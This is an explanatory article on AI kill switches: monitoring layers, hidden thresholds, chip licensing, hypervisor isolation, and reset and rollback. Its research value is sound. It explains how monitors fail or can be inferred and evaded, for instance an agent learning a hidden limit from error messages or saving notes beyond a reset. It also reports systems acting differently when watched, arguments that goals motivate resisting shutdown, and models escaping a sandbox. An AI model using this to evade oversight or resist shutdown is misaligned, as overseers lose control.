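# Hidden monitoring and reset mechanisms as controls on AI systems that exceed their limits

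## What a monitoring and reset layer is

A monitoring layer is hardware, software or a group of people, separate from an AI system, that watches the system. When the system passes a set limit, the layer slows it, stops it or returns it to an earlier state. Refineries and chemical plants have long relied on similar equipment for automatic shutdown. In 2026 American politicians proposed requiring something like it for advanced AI, usually calling it a "kill switch", the common term for any means of rapid shutdown. In some versions of the idea, the AI system has no information that it is being watched.

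In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to buy advertising space. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. This one also has access to a payment account and is allowed to spend $500 a day. A separate program, running on another machine with its own login, adds up the day's transactions once a minute. If the total passes $500, the program freezes the account, stops the agent and restores the copy saved the day before, including its memory and settings.

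### The four parts

The $500 ceiling is the limit, a stated bound on what the system may do or use. The running total is the detector, which determines whether the agent has passed the limit. The decision rule sets the response, which here is to halt the agent immediately and restore a copy without consulting a person. The frozen account and the machinery that stops and reloads the agent make up the actuator, which carries out the response. Any such layer needs all four parts, although a person may fill one or more of the roles.

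Each part can fail while the others work. If the program counts a refund as a purchase, it may halt an agent that has stayed within its budget. This is called a false trip, where a trip is the moment the layer acts. The program may also miss a violation if the agent can use a second account that the program does not read. Even with a flawless detector, there is a delay between the violation and the moment the system actually stops, called the response time. An agent able to spend $200 a minute can be almost $200 over the limit before a once-a-minute check detects it, and it keeps spending until the freeze takes effect. Loading yesterday's copy then restores the agent but does not recover the money.

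Not all commercial spending controls include an actuator. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a company's guide for people who run agents, uses OpenAI's documentation to distinguish two kinds. A spend alert is only a detector. It notifies the team when usage reaches a threshold but blocks nothing, so any response is left to whoever reads the message. A separate hard-limit setting makes further requests to the model fail.

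The chief executive of the billing firm Maxio told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, about an agent that ran up the bill over one weekend. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, the agent drew on a prepaid balance that charged the executive's card another $1,000 whenever it reached zero. This arrangement had a threshold, a way to detect when spending reached it, and an automatic response, but the response was to supply more money.

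A larger loss involved an agent that a financial-services company used to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a review of business AI security by Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) reported it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it retried in a loop. Nobody had attacked it. It made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and ran up a $50,000 bill. At more than four requests a second and over $800 a minute, a supervisor who took ten minutes to notice would have lost over $8,000. Churchill argues that the company needed a ceiling that halts the agent and had at best a dashboard, which is hard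 to dispute at that speed.

### From slowing down to reset

Shutdown is only one of several possible responses. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI developers to keep a means of shutdown, lists a graduated set: throttling a system, disabling or restricting one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For the advertising agent, throttling, the mildest response, would limit it to one purchase an hour. Disabling a capability would take away its payment account but still let it compare prices. Suspension would pause it until someone had looked at the day's orders, and shutdown would stop it from running.

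Reset returns a system to an earlier state by restarting it, clearing its memory or restoring an older version. It is hard to place at the end of a scale of severity, because it is in one way milder than shutdown and leaves the company with a working agent. But an agent that overspent may do so again if the cause was already present in the restored version.

An older version of an AI system is often an older set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Halting one running copy therefore does not affect any other, and a layer that controls only one company's servers cannot control a copy on someone else's.

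Responses also vary in breadth. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji write in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and can block one network address or cut the links between many. Broader actions disrupt more bystanders. They add that the appropriate switch depends on the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to deal with a malicious customer, but an agent that has left its contained environment without its operator noticing may require several broad interventions by different organisations at once.

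*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, gives a definition of an off-switch that many AI researchers have accepted: "a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system". It gives several reasons why effective shutdown is hard to achieve. The parts of a system may run in many places. Some systems do work, such as driving, that something else must take over the instant they stop. A system might also act to prevent its own shutdown.

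### What designers can hide, and from whom

Song and colleagues note that AI systems can behave substantially differently depending on whether they infer that they are in a simulation or in the real world, and that researchers have already seen this in current systems. This is the basis for hiding a monitor, because a system that stays within its limits only when it sees signs of being watched would pass every open inspection. In hidden monitoring, the designers keep the monitoring's existence, timing or thresholds from the system, and hiding each has quite different effects.

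Suppose first that the monitor's existence is secret, and the advertising agent's instructions, files and accounts contain no trace of the program that reads its transactions. The agent then has no reason to adjust its conduct to the monitor, so the monitor's records are more informative. But a monitor the agent doesn't know about cannot deter it, and a single leak ends the secrecy.

Hidden timing works more like a tax audit. The agent's instructions mention the checks but not their timing. The program might examine any purchase, so the prospect of a check can influence all of them, even if the program examines only a fraction. This kind of secrecy still works if the general scheme is disclosed, provided the schedule is unpredictable.

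The designers might instead reveal the monitor and its schedule but withhold the threshold that triggers it. The agent then cannot settle just below the threshold, at $499 a day. But an agent willing to obey cannot comply precisely with a threshold it does not know, so the layer will sometimes halt it for a violation it would otherwise have avoided. One compromise is to publish that threshold and conceal a second, more sensitive one that alerts a person without halting the agent.

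A hidden threshold also becomes less secret with use. Guildwise HQ notes that when Anthropic customers reach a spending limit they have set, further requests return an error message with the time access will resume. An agent that receives such a message learns that a limit exists and roughly where it is. If a reset then clears its memory, the agent loses this knowledge unless it has saved notes somewhere the reset does not reach.

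A switch can also be hidden from the owner of the hardware. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip might need a keep-alive signal, a message that must keep arriving, perhaps every minute, for the system to go on running. He did not describe the signal as secret, but if a manufacturer built the same circuit into chips without telling the buyers, the manufacturer or its government would control a hidden switch. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that whoever has technical control of a switch may not be the developer or owner of the technology. While hiding a threshold from an advertising agent raises questions about the agent's behaviour, hiding a switch from the company or country that bought the chips raises questions of trade, sovereignty and trust between people, which may have nothing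 to do with the AI system.

### Economic and political control

Economic control means enforceable limits on what a system can spend, what it can trade and how much computing power it can use. The company that runs the system usually sets them, but a bank can also cap an account, an exchange can cap a trading position, and a provider can reject requests over budget. Computing power is included because a system needs it for everything else it does, including running more copies of itself. Song and colleagues describe how hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into the chips, could let the firms that rent out computing power see who is running what, where, and how much of it. Similar tools could block jobs that fail an authentication check. They see engineering as the main obstacle, because somebody still has to build the tools and fit them into working data centres.

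Political control means that a public authority can stop the system, even when its owner would prefer to keep it running. The 2026 bills in Congress would create such a power. To use it, officials would need more than a legal order. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, they would have to find the source of the incident, identify the least disruptive intervention that would halt it, know who can carry out that intervention and how to reach them, and have a way to check that it worked.

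A system can be under one kind of control without the other. The advertising agent has a tight budget, but no ministry has heard of it or could find the machine it runs on. A government that could cut power to a data centre within minutes might have no way to cap what a trading agent running there buys, and might hesitate to shut down the whole centre over a few bad trades.

### Turing, Wiener and the emergency stop

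The model most people have in mind comes from industry. "In a factory, it's one big switch", Nitzberg told Hall, before calling the AI equivalent more of an aspiration than a reality. The factory switch is only an actuator, because a worker has to see the danger, decide to act and press it. The safety systems of refineries and chemical plants contain all four parts and automatically halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

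Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested in a radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May 1951 in a series by five British computing pioneers, and *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the surviving transcripts. The remark was closer to a concession than to the proposal it is often taken for. Even if people could control the machines this way, Turing thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He did not discuss how people would recognise when to turn off the power.

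In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the popular assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they have built. He argued that machines act faster than people within their range, and that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. A driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly. Similarly, when a machine processes its data faster than anyone can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

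Wiener's medical comparison fits the four parts closely. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, which are the actuator, but be unable to stand because the detector has failed and he gets no signals about his body's position. In Wiener's economic example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

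An automatic detector solves part of this problem, since software can read transactions as fast as an agent makes them, but it still has to judge whether they break a limit. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics which holds that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. A simple counter can enforce a spending cap because it doesn't need to understand why the agent bought anything. A counter can't enforce a limit such as "do not manipulate the market", so the detector may need abilities close to those of the system it watches.

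*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) returned to Turing's remark and asked how hard it would be to carry out. Some commentators had held that an AI system would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed one in. The opposing view is that almost any goal supplies a reason, because a system that is off cannot achieve it. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If that is right, switching off a highly capable system could be a contest against a strong opponent, which the paper compared to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten a leading human professional.

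### Can an outside layer hold a capable system?

An owner can easily stop a system that runs on servers they control. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial" and can amount to unplugging a cable, while doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought the idea of a single switch was reductive because so many connected technologies are involved. For cases between a local and a worldwide shutdown, the open question is whether a layer outside a capable system can keep it within its limits when the system works faster than its supervisors, may anticipate the layer's response, and earns money for the people who would have to stop it.

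No single kind of evidence is enough to judge these mechanisms. Published designs show what engineers could build. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what a goal-seeking system would do about an off switch or a hidden inspector, but the conclusions are only as good as the assumptions about the system's knowledge and goals. Reliability calculations estimate how often a monitor would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Laboratory experiments can give real models opportunities to cross a limit, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. Incidents at AI companies are not tests, so they avoid this problem, but they are few, and outsiders mostly learn of them from the companies. Other industries have decades of records on automatic shutdown, but only for equipment that does not plan ahead. Legal and political studies examine who may order a stop,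 who can carry it out, and what they would lose by doing so.

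## Designs for detecting a violation and stopping the system

The cheapest monitoring layer is ordinary software that sits between an agent and whatever it acts on. ZeroCopy's *The Problem Is Architectural*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a supervisor for trading agents that holds the only key able to sign a transaction. The agent submits each trade as a request. The supervisor compares the request with the owner's policy, checks whether the kill switch is on, checks the request rate and trade value against fixed caps, and then signs or rejects the trade. With the kill switch on, the agent can still run and queue decisions, but none reaches the market.

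A supervisor that checks each trade before signing it blocks any trade over the cap, so the agent can't overspend between checks, as the advertising agent could when its purchases were counted once a minute. But every legitimate trade has to wait for the check, and the supervisor can block only transactions that need its signing key.

Permissions can work similarly. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default with its network access off, and the computer's operating system confines it to a sandbox, a closed-off area that usually contains only the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a further layer, an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. If the agent tries to cross the boundary, this layer pauses that action without affecting the rest of the work.

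Other products rely on a person to trigger the shutdown. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company Salesforce offers an "Agent Kill Switch" through its MuleSoft business. An operator can halt one request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but that depends on the agent having no other credentials.

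### A second model as the detector

A person who must approve every request to cross a limit soon becomes the slowest part of the system. Codex users can send these requests to a second AI model instead. This reviewer judges each request by what the user wanted, where the agent is working, what the security rules allow and what the action would probably lead to. If it refuses, the working agent is instructed to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI notes that the reviewer replaces the person but does not expand the set of folders the agent can write to or turn on the network. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer, which has no task to finish, because it optimises the working agent to finish tasks, and this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

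This reviewer receives only the requests that reach the boundary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader monitor, which the company uses when training and testing its own models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. When they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

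Doubt therefore leads to a pause, which is a cautious default. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between the first sign of trouble and the alert, so an hour can pass before anyone stops the system, even when everybody meets the deadlines. The agent that ran up a $50,000 cloud bill did so in less than an hour. The monitor also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20% as much as the activity it watches, though the share varies widely.

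OpenAI automated the stop as well for public use of its Astra model. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and halts anything that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while in software that calls the model directly, the task just stops. OpenAI warns that the classifiers can halt legitimate work by mistake, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

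Monitors like these work best when a model reasons in readable language. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which saves computing power but makes it much harder for people to monitor what the model is doing and why. Detectors that inspect internal activity do not need readable reasoning, but staff who have half an hour to judge an alarm need it and would have less of it.

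### Isolating the model from its monitor

A model skilled at finding flaws in software might find one in any software that supervises it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that a dangerous model will study its enclosure to escape. The proposed design is a hypervisor, control software that runs beneath other software and governs its access to the machine. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the programs it supervises, and traces of its activity can leak to them. Guillotine gives the model its own cores and memory, with no wiring that would let it reach the hypervisor's cores or memory. The hypervisor, however, can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one step at a time or power it down.

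To use a network, disk or graphics chip, the model has to write a request into shared memory and signal a hypervisor core. The core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device and writes the result to the shared memory. Every input and output therefore passes through the hypervisor, which can log, alter or block it. The hypervisor's existence isn't hidden, since the model's code has to use its interface. Guillotine is designed to hide the details of how the enclosure works, which a model would need to plan an escape.

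Either a misbehaviour detector or the human administrators can trip the system, which then moves along a scale of six isolation levels. The first level is standard operation. The second, "probation", restricts the model's inputs or outputs and can add logging. At the "severed" level, the hypervisor closes all the model's channels but leaves it powered so that investigators can examine its memory. "Offline" powers everything down and physically disconnects the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so they must be replaced before the model can run again, and "immolation" destroys the hardware by fire, flooding or similar means.

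Seven administrators control the isolation scale. Tightening the isolation takes three votes and loosening it takes five, and the hypervisor software can only tighten it. Any three administrators can therefore stop the model and keep it stopped, even if it has deceived the other four. Three mistaken administrators could also shut down or even destroy a service that was behaving properly.

The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange a regular heartbeat, and if either stops receiving it, the system goes offline. Engineers call this design fail-closed because a fault in the monitoring layer stops the system, whereas a fail-open design would leave it running. Guillotine needs specially built processors, and Mickens and colleagues accept that it would make models more expensive to run. They want governments to require it for models that pose systemic risk, and suggest reducing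 legal liability for companies that comply.

### A message that disables the processor

Guillotine rebuilds the whole computer around the model. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, implements in hardware only the part that slows or stops the processor. It adds a small circuit to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. A trusted monitor outside the chip determines when to act and sends a 64-byte message. The circuit, which no software command can bypass, inspects data on its way to memory, at a point invisible to both the operating system and the model. When the circuit detects the message, it authenticates it with a secret key stored on the chip, uses a counter to reject copies of earlier messages, and then throttles or disables the processor.

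Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to describe and simulate chips before manufacture. In tests on two GPU designs, it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between states. Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than two millionths of a second at a billion cycles a second, so almost all of the response time would come from the monitor that decides whether to send the message. The cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area.

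The thesis also describes an attempt to hide the message itself by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences. This worked less well, because statistical analysis could pick out the sentences and decoding them left a recognisable pattern in the chip's activity.

*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, describes a milder response, a circuit that slows the movement of data in a GPU without switching anything off. Malek simulated cuts to different parts of the GPU's memory system to find where they would limit performance most, and chose the shared memory banks. The circuit can make some of these banks unavailable while the chip is running.

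Forzani's circuit acts only when it receives a message. In this respect the design fails open, because the processor keeps running if the monitor misses the violation or somebody cuts the connection between the monitor and the chip.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

A licensed chip, by contrast, stops unless a message arrives. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The proposal was aimed mainly at smuggled chips, but withholding a licence would also stop a chip running a dangerous model. The report rejected secret monitoring of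 users and argued that the scheme did not need it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that the signal has to keep a chip on rather than turn it off, because nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

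1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number so long that it will almost certainly never recur. The number goes to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, and sends it back.
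4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. A valid licence raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. If the allowance reaches zero before another valid licence arrives, the block halts its operation and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

If a digger cuts the cable between a data centre and the authoriser, nothing happens at first, because every block still has some allowance. If the chips have just received licences that last three days, the operator has three days to restore the connection. If it is still down after that, the chips stop across the whole building even though nobody has broken a rule, which is a false trip. As remedies, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency routes for delivering them, including satellite links and the physical transport of storage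 devices.

A power cut during the same outage would be worse. The allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power, and the operator cannot keep spare licences because the next one has to match a new random number. An earlier version, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would be added to existing chips through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. It handles power cuts better because each chip could store several unused licences and load one after restarting. But an owner who had saved up licences could also keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them.

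The most serious accident would be losing the authoriser's private keys. The matching public keys are part of the chips' wiring, so nobody could ever license those chips again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The authoriser would also run a very large computer service. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day for each of 1,000 blocks on a million chips, or two billion licences a day.

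A longer licence makes the scheme more tolerant of accidents but slower to stop a system. With Nitzberg's message every minute, a chip would halt about a minute after the authorities withheld the message, but a two-minute network fault would also halt it. With three-day licences, the fault would have no effect, but a system that had exceeded its limit might run for three days after the decision to stop it. A softer response than halting the chip would make accidents less disruptive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

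The blocks would take up little space. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Time is a bigger obstacle. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, with resistance to physical tampering as the main technical challenge. Ansari cites a further four years for the chips to spread widely enough, and expects many states to reject a switch that someone else controls.

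### Cutting a building's network or power

Cutting off a building requires no new technology, but the cutoff mechanism does not detect violations. A data centre's electricity meter can reveal a large and sustained computing job. According to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often they would cause a false alarm. Someone must therefore decide when to cut off the building, based on information from elsewhere. The site's operators can do this if someone can tell them that the system is in their building. Vermeer attached the same condition to every containment tool he discussed with Hall.

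Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can act more selectively by suspending a customer's account or restricting the chips it can use. Ansari rates this as deployable now because providers already do it routinely. It has no effect on computers that the customer owns, or on work that the customer moves to a provider in another country.

### Narrow and blunt measures

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by intervention level (the layer of technology where the switch acts) and intervention owner (the organisation that has technical control of it and can execute an order). The table applies their scheme to the designs in this section.

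| Level | Likely owner | Narrow measure | Blunt measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Company using the agent | Reject one transaction | Halt every agent on the company's account |
| AI model | Developer of the model | Pause one task | Withdraw the model from all users |
| Chip | Holder of the licensing keys | Throttle one processor | Withhold licences from every chip |
| Network | Data-centre or network operator | Block one address | Disconnect the building |
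| Power | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building |

Responders need more information to use a narrow measure than a broad one. To reject a prohibited transaction, a supervisor has to identify it among thousands of legitimate ones, whereas cutting power to a building requires only the address. Responders who cannot tell which agent is responsible may have only broad measures left, which an owner will be most reluctant to use on uncertain evidence.

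A company that uses an agent can use its records and instructions to judge whether a purchase was reasonable, but its supervisor runs on software that the agent might be able to tamper with. The operator of a data centre has a switch that is much harder for a model to reach, but may know nothing about what the model is doing. A workable layer would have to get information from the company to the operator quickly. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that emergency controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Without the right policies, he said, "they have no prayer in a kill switch system."

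### Limits that can be counted and limits that must be judged

Designs are most convincing when the limit is a number, such as dollars spent, requests per minute or hours of processor time. Petrie's firmware scheme measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. The sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they would be easy to tamper with. A cloud provider can add up processor hours from its billing records and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at a customer's data or code.

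A rule such as "Do not deceive the user" has no unit of measurement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both caps on the computing power used to train a model and thresholds for what the model can do, such as replicating itself autonomously. Checking a cap only requires adding up the computing power used. Checking an ability requires someone to devise a test and decide whether the model tried its hardest. Intent is even harder to check, since the same file transfer may be a backup or a theft depending on its purpose.

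A counter can be a few lines of code or a small circuit, simple enough for engineers to check completely, and a model cannot change its total by argument. A detector that has to interpret what it reads can be mistaken or misled. The hardware designs are mostly proposals for better actuators and leave this problem to others. Mickens and colleagues call the definition of rogue behaviour "a subtle matter" and treat the detector as a black box. Forzani's circuit acts on signals from a monitor that Forzani assumes is trustworthy, and Petrie's 2025 paper does not cover how authorisers decide. OpenAI's staged monitor does attempt the judgement, but people still make the final decision on the most serious alarms during training and testing.

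Counted limits are weak because the number is usually a proxy for something else. An agent can stay under a limit of $500 a day and spend all of the money on fraud. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore soon loses its original meaning. Existing designs could still be quite useful for economic control, where the owner often wants to restrict the amount spent or computed itself. A government that wants to stop a system because of its behavior needs a kind of detector that these designs leave unspecified.

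### Testing a design before use

Engineers can settle some questions about a switch without connecting it to a dangerous model. They can use simulation to check whether a circuit rejects a forged message, how long the check takes and how much of the chip it occupies. Mickens and colleagues also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, which other researchers have achieved for small hypervisors. But such a proof covers only what the specification describes, and it would not rule out the model persuading a technician to add a cable.

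Many of the hardware designs have not reached the prototype stage. Ansari lists off-switches in chips among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and circuits like Forzani's have been simulated but not manufactured. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion of Guillotine is speculative, because the systems it is meant to contain did not exist when they wrote.

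Even testing the finished product has limits, because testers can try only the failures they think of, while a capable model may search for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during evaluations run without the company's reasoning monitors, its models escaped a sandbox that it had tested and validated.

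## Designs for resetting a system to an earlier state

Small computers in appliances, vehicles and spacecraft often contain a simple automatic reset called a watchdog timer. A counter runs down, and the program must keep setting it back to its starting value. If the counter reaches zero, a circuit restarts the device. For example, if the counter takes one second to run down and the program gets stuck in an endless loop, it stops setting the counter back and the device restarts within a second. This works like a keep-alive signal, except that the monitored program sends the signal instead of an outside authority.

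Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, describes a space mission that failed because its designers had not used the processor's built-in watchdog timer. On 7 May 1994, a computer on the Clementine spacecraft froze with one or more thrusters firing. The designers had put a time limit on thruster firing in the software, but the software had frozen too. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes, with no effect. A hardware reset revived the computer, but by then the fuel was almost gone, and the craft never made its planned trip to an asteroid.

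A watchdog detects only that the clearing signal has stopped, and a faulty program may keep sending it. In a common example from *Watchdogs & Recovery*, an engineering notebook, a programmer puts the clearing instruction in a routine triggered by a hardware clock, so the routine keeps clearing the timer after the main program has hung. Ganssle saw a worse case in an industrial gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. After a crash, the watchdog closed the lead shutter, but the crashed code kept running and reopened it while an executive had his head in the path of the beam.

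Better designs make a faulty program less likely to clear the timer accidentally. A windowed watchdog restarts the device if the clearing signal comes too early or too late. Ganssle recommends clearing the timer only after the program has done several unrelated things correctly. *Proper watchdog timer use* (2014) stresses that every task on the device should take part, but warns that even then a watchdog mitigates only some types of fault.

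An AI agent that exceeds its spending limit is usually running normally, so it would still signal any watchdog timer on schedule. A monitoring layer therefore needs a detector that examines what the agent does. Watchdog design is more useful as a guide to the actuator, the part that carries out the reset. Ganssle wants it to be independent of the main processor and impossible for the software to reprogram. He advises engineers to "assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity." He was writing about ordinary bugs, but the advice also suits a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

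### Four kinds of reset

The mildest way to reset an AI system is to restart its process, which is one running copy of a program. This removes what the program held only in working memory, such as the current conversation, a half-finished plan and open connections. Saved files, stored passwords and model weights remain. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents* that designers usually build agents to start each task afresh. Restarting such an agent removes nearly everything it has picked up while working.

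Some agents carry memory between tasks, and a restart leaves it intact. Clearing that memory removes the agent's notes on users, past work and earlier mistakes, but it may leave other things that shape the agent's next action. Ding and colleagues include permissions, lists of unfinished work, and triggers that determine when the agent acts among these. Information from a deleted record can also survive in a summary that the agent made from it.

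*ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every change, so a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier one instead of wiping the memory completely. Somebody still has to work out which snapshot predates the problem, which is difficult if an attacker planted a false memory that had no effect for weeks. Ding and colleagues, who examined 435 works, call rollback the rarest capability and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to recovering it.

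Rebuilding the working environment replaces the files, installed software and running programs that the agent uses. It removes damage within that environment, along with any tools or hidden accounts the agent created there. It does not change the model's weights or any memory stored elsewhere. The rebuild has to cover running programs as well as files. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), several agent frameworks undo only the file edits, which leaves running programs holding information that no longer matches the files.

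Restoring older model weights removes what the model learned in training after the company saved that version, including useful improvements. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Restoring the weights does not reset the agent's saved memory or its environment, and it leaves in place other copies of the faulty weights and any models derived from them. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that a whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version in use on 29 July.

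### One agent, three kinds of damage

Suppose an AI purchasing agent has paid a supplier $400 for goods nobody wanted and written files to an outside storage service. In training, it also learned to split large purchases into small ones so that none needs approval. The table shows which problems each reset undoes.

| Reset | Payment | Files on the outside service | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
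| Restart the process | Remains | Remain | Remains |
| Clear the agent's memory | Remains, and the agent may lose its record of it | Remain, and the agent may lose track of them | Remains |
| Rebuild the working environment | Remains | Remain | Remains |
| Restore older weights | Remains | Remain | Removed, if the older version predates it |

The four resets together do not reverse the payment or delete the files. The company has to ask the supplier for a refund and delete the files through the storage service's own controls.

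A reset can also make the payment problem worse. If the company restores the agent to a point just before the payment, the agent has no record of it and may send another $400. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a system called ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

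*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's information from its effects on the world. The information is data, so an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether anyone can undo the effects depends on the type of action. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, which the purchasing agent could meet as follows:

- **No effect:** it looks up a price.
- **Restorable:** it edits a private file that has a saved earlier version.
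- **Compensable:** it places an order that the seller will cancel for a known fee.
- **Hard to recover:** it changes access rights that only another person can change back.
- **Irreversible:** it sends a confidential price list to a competitor.

In this scheme, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, the agent or its operator already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The purchasing agent's files on the storage service might meet all three conditions until a stranger downloads them, which would violate the third.

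Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call and labelled 115 of them irreversible. These draft labels are probably not very reliable. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the rest, the review rated 67 harder to undo than the draft did, and six easier. Much of the disagreement concerned whether an outsider might have observed the action and who could carry out the recovery.

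Outside services could make more actions reversible. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service provide an "undo" request for every request it accepts and state the conditions for undoing it in its reply. Some requests might be reversible only for a limited time. A cloud provider might cancel a rented computer but keep the money, and other services might offer no undo. If one service calls several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain. It would be too late to undo an action with a one-hour undo period if the monitor took a day to detect the violation.

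*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) plus compensating actions for effects that have already occurred. Where no compensation is possible, the only protection is to act before the effect occurs. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the current state before any destructive action and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

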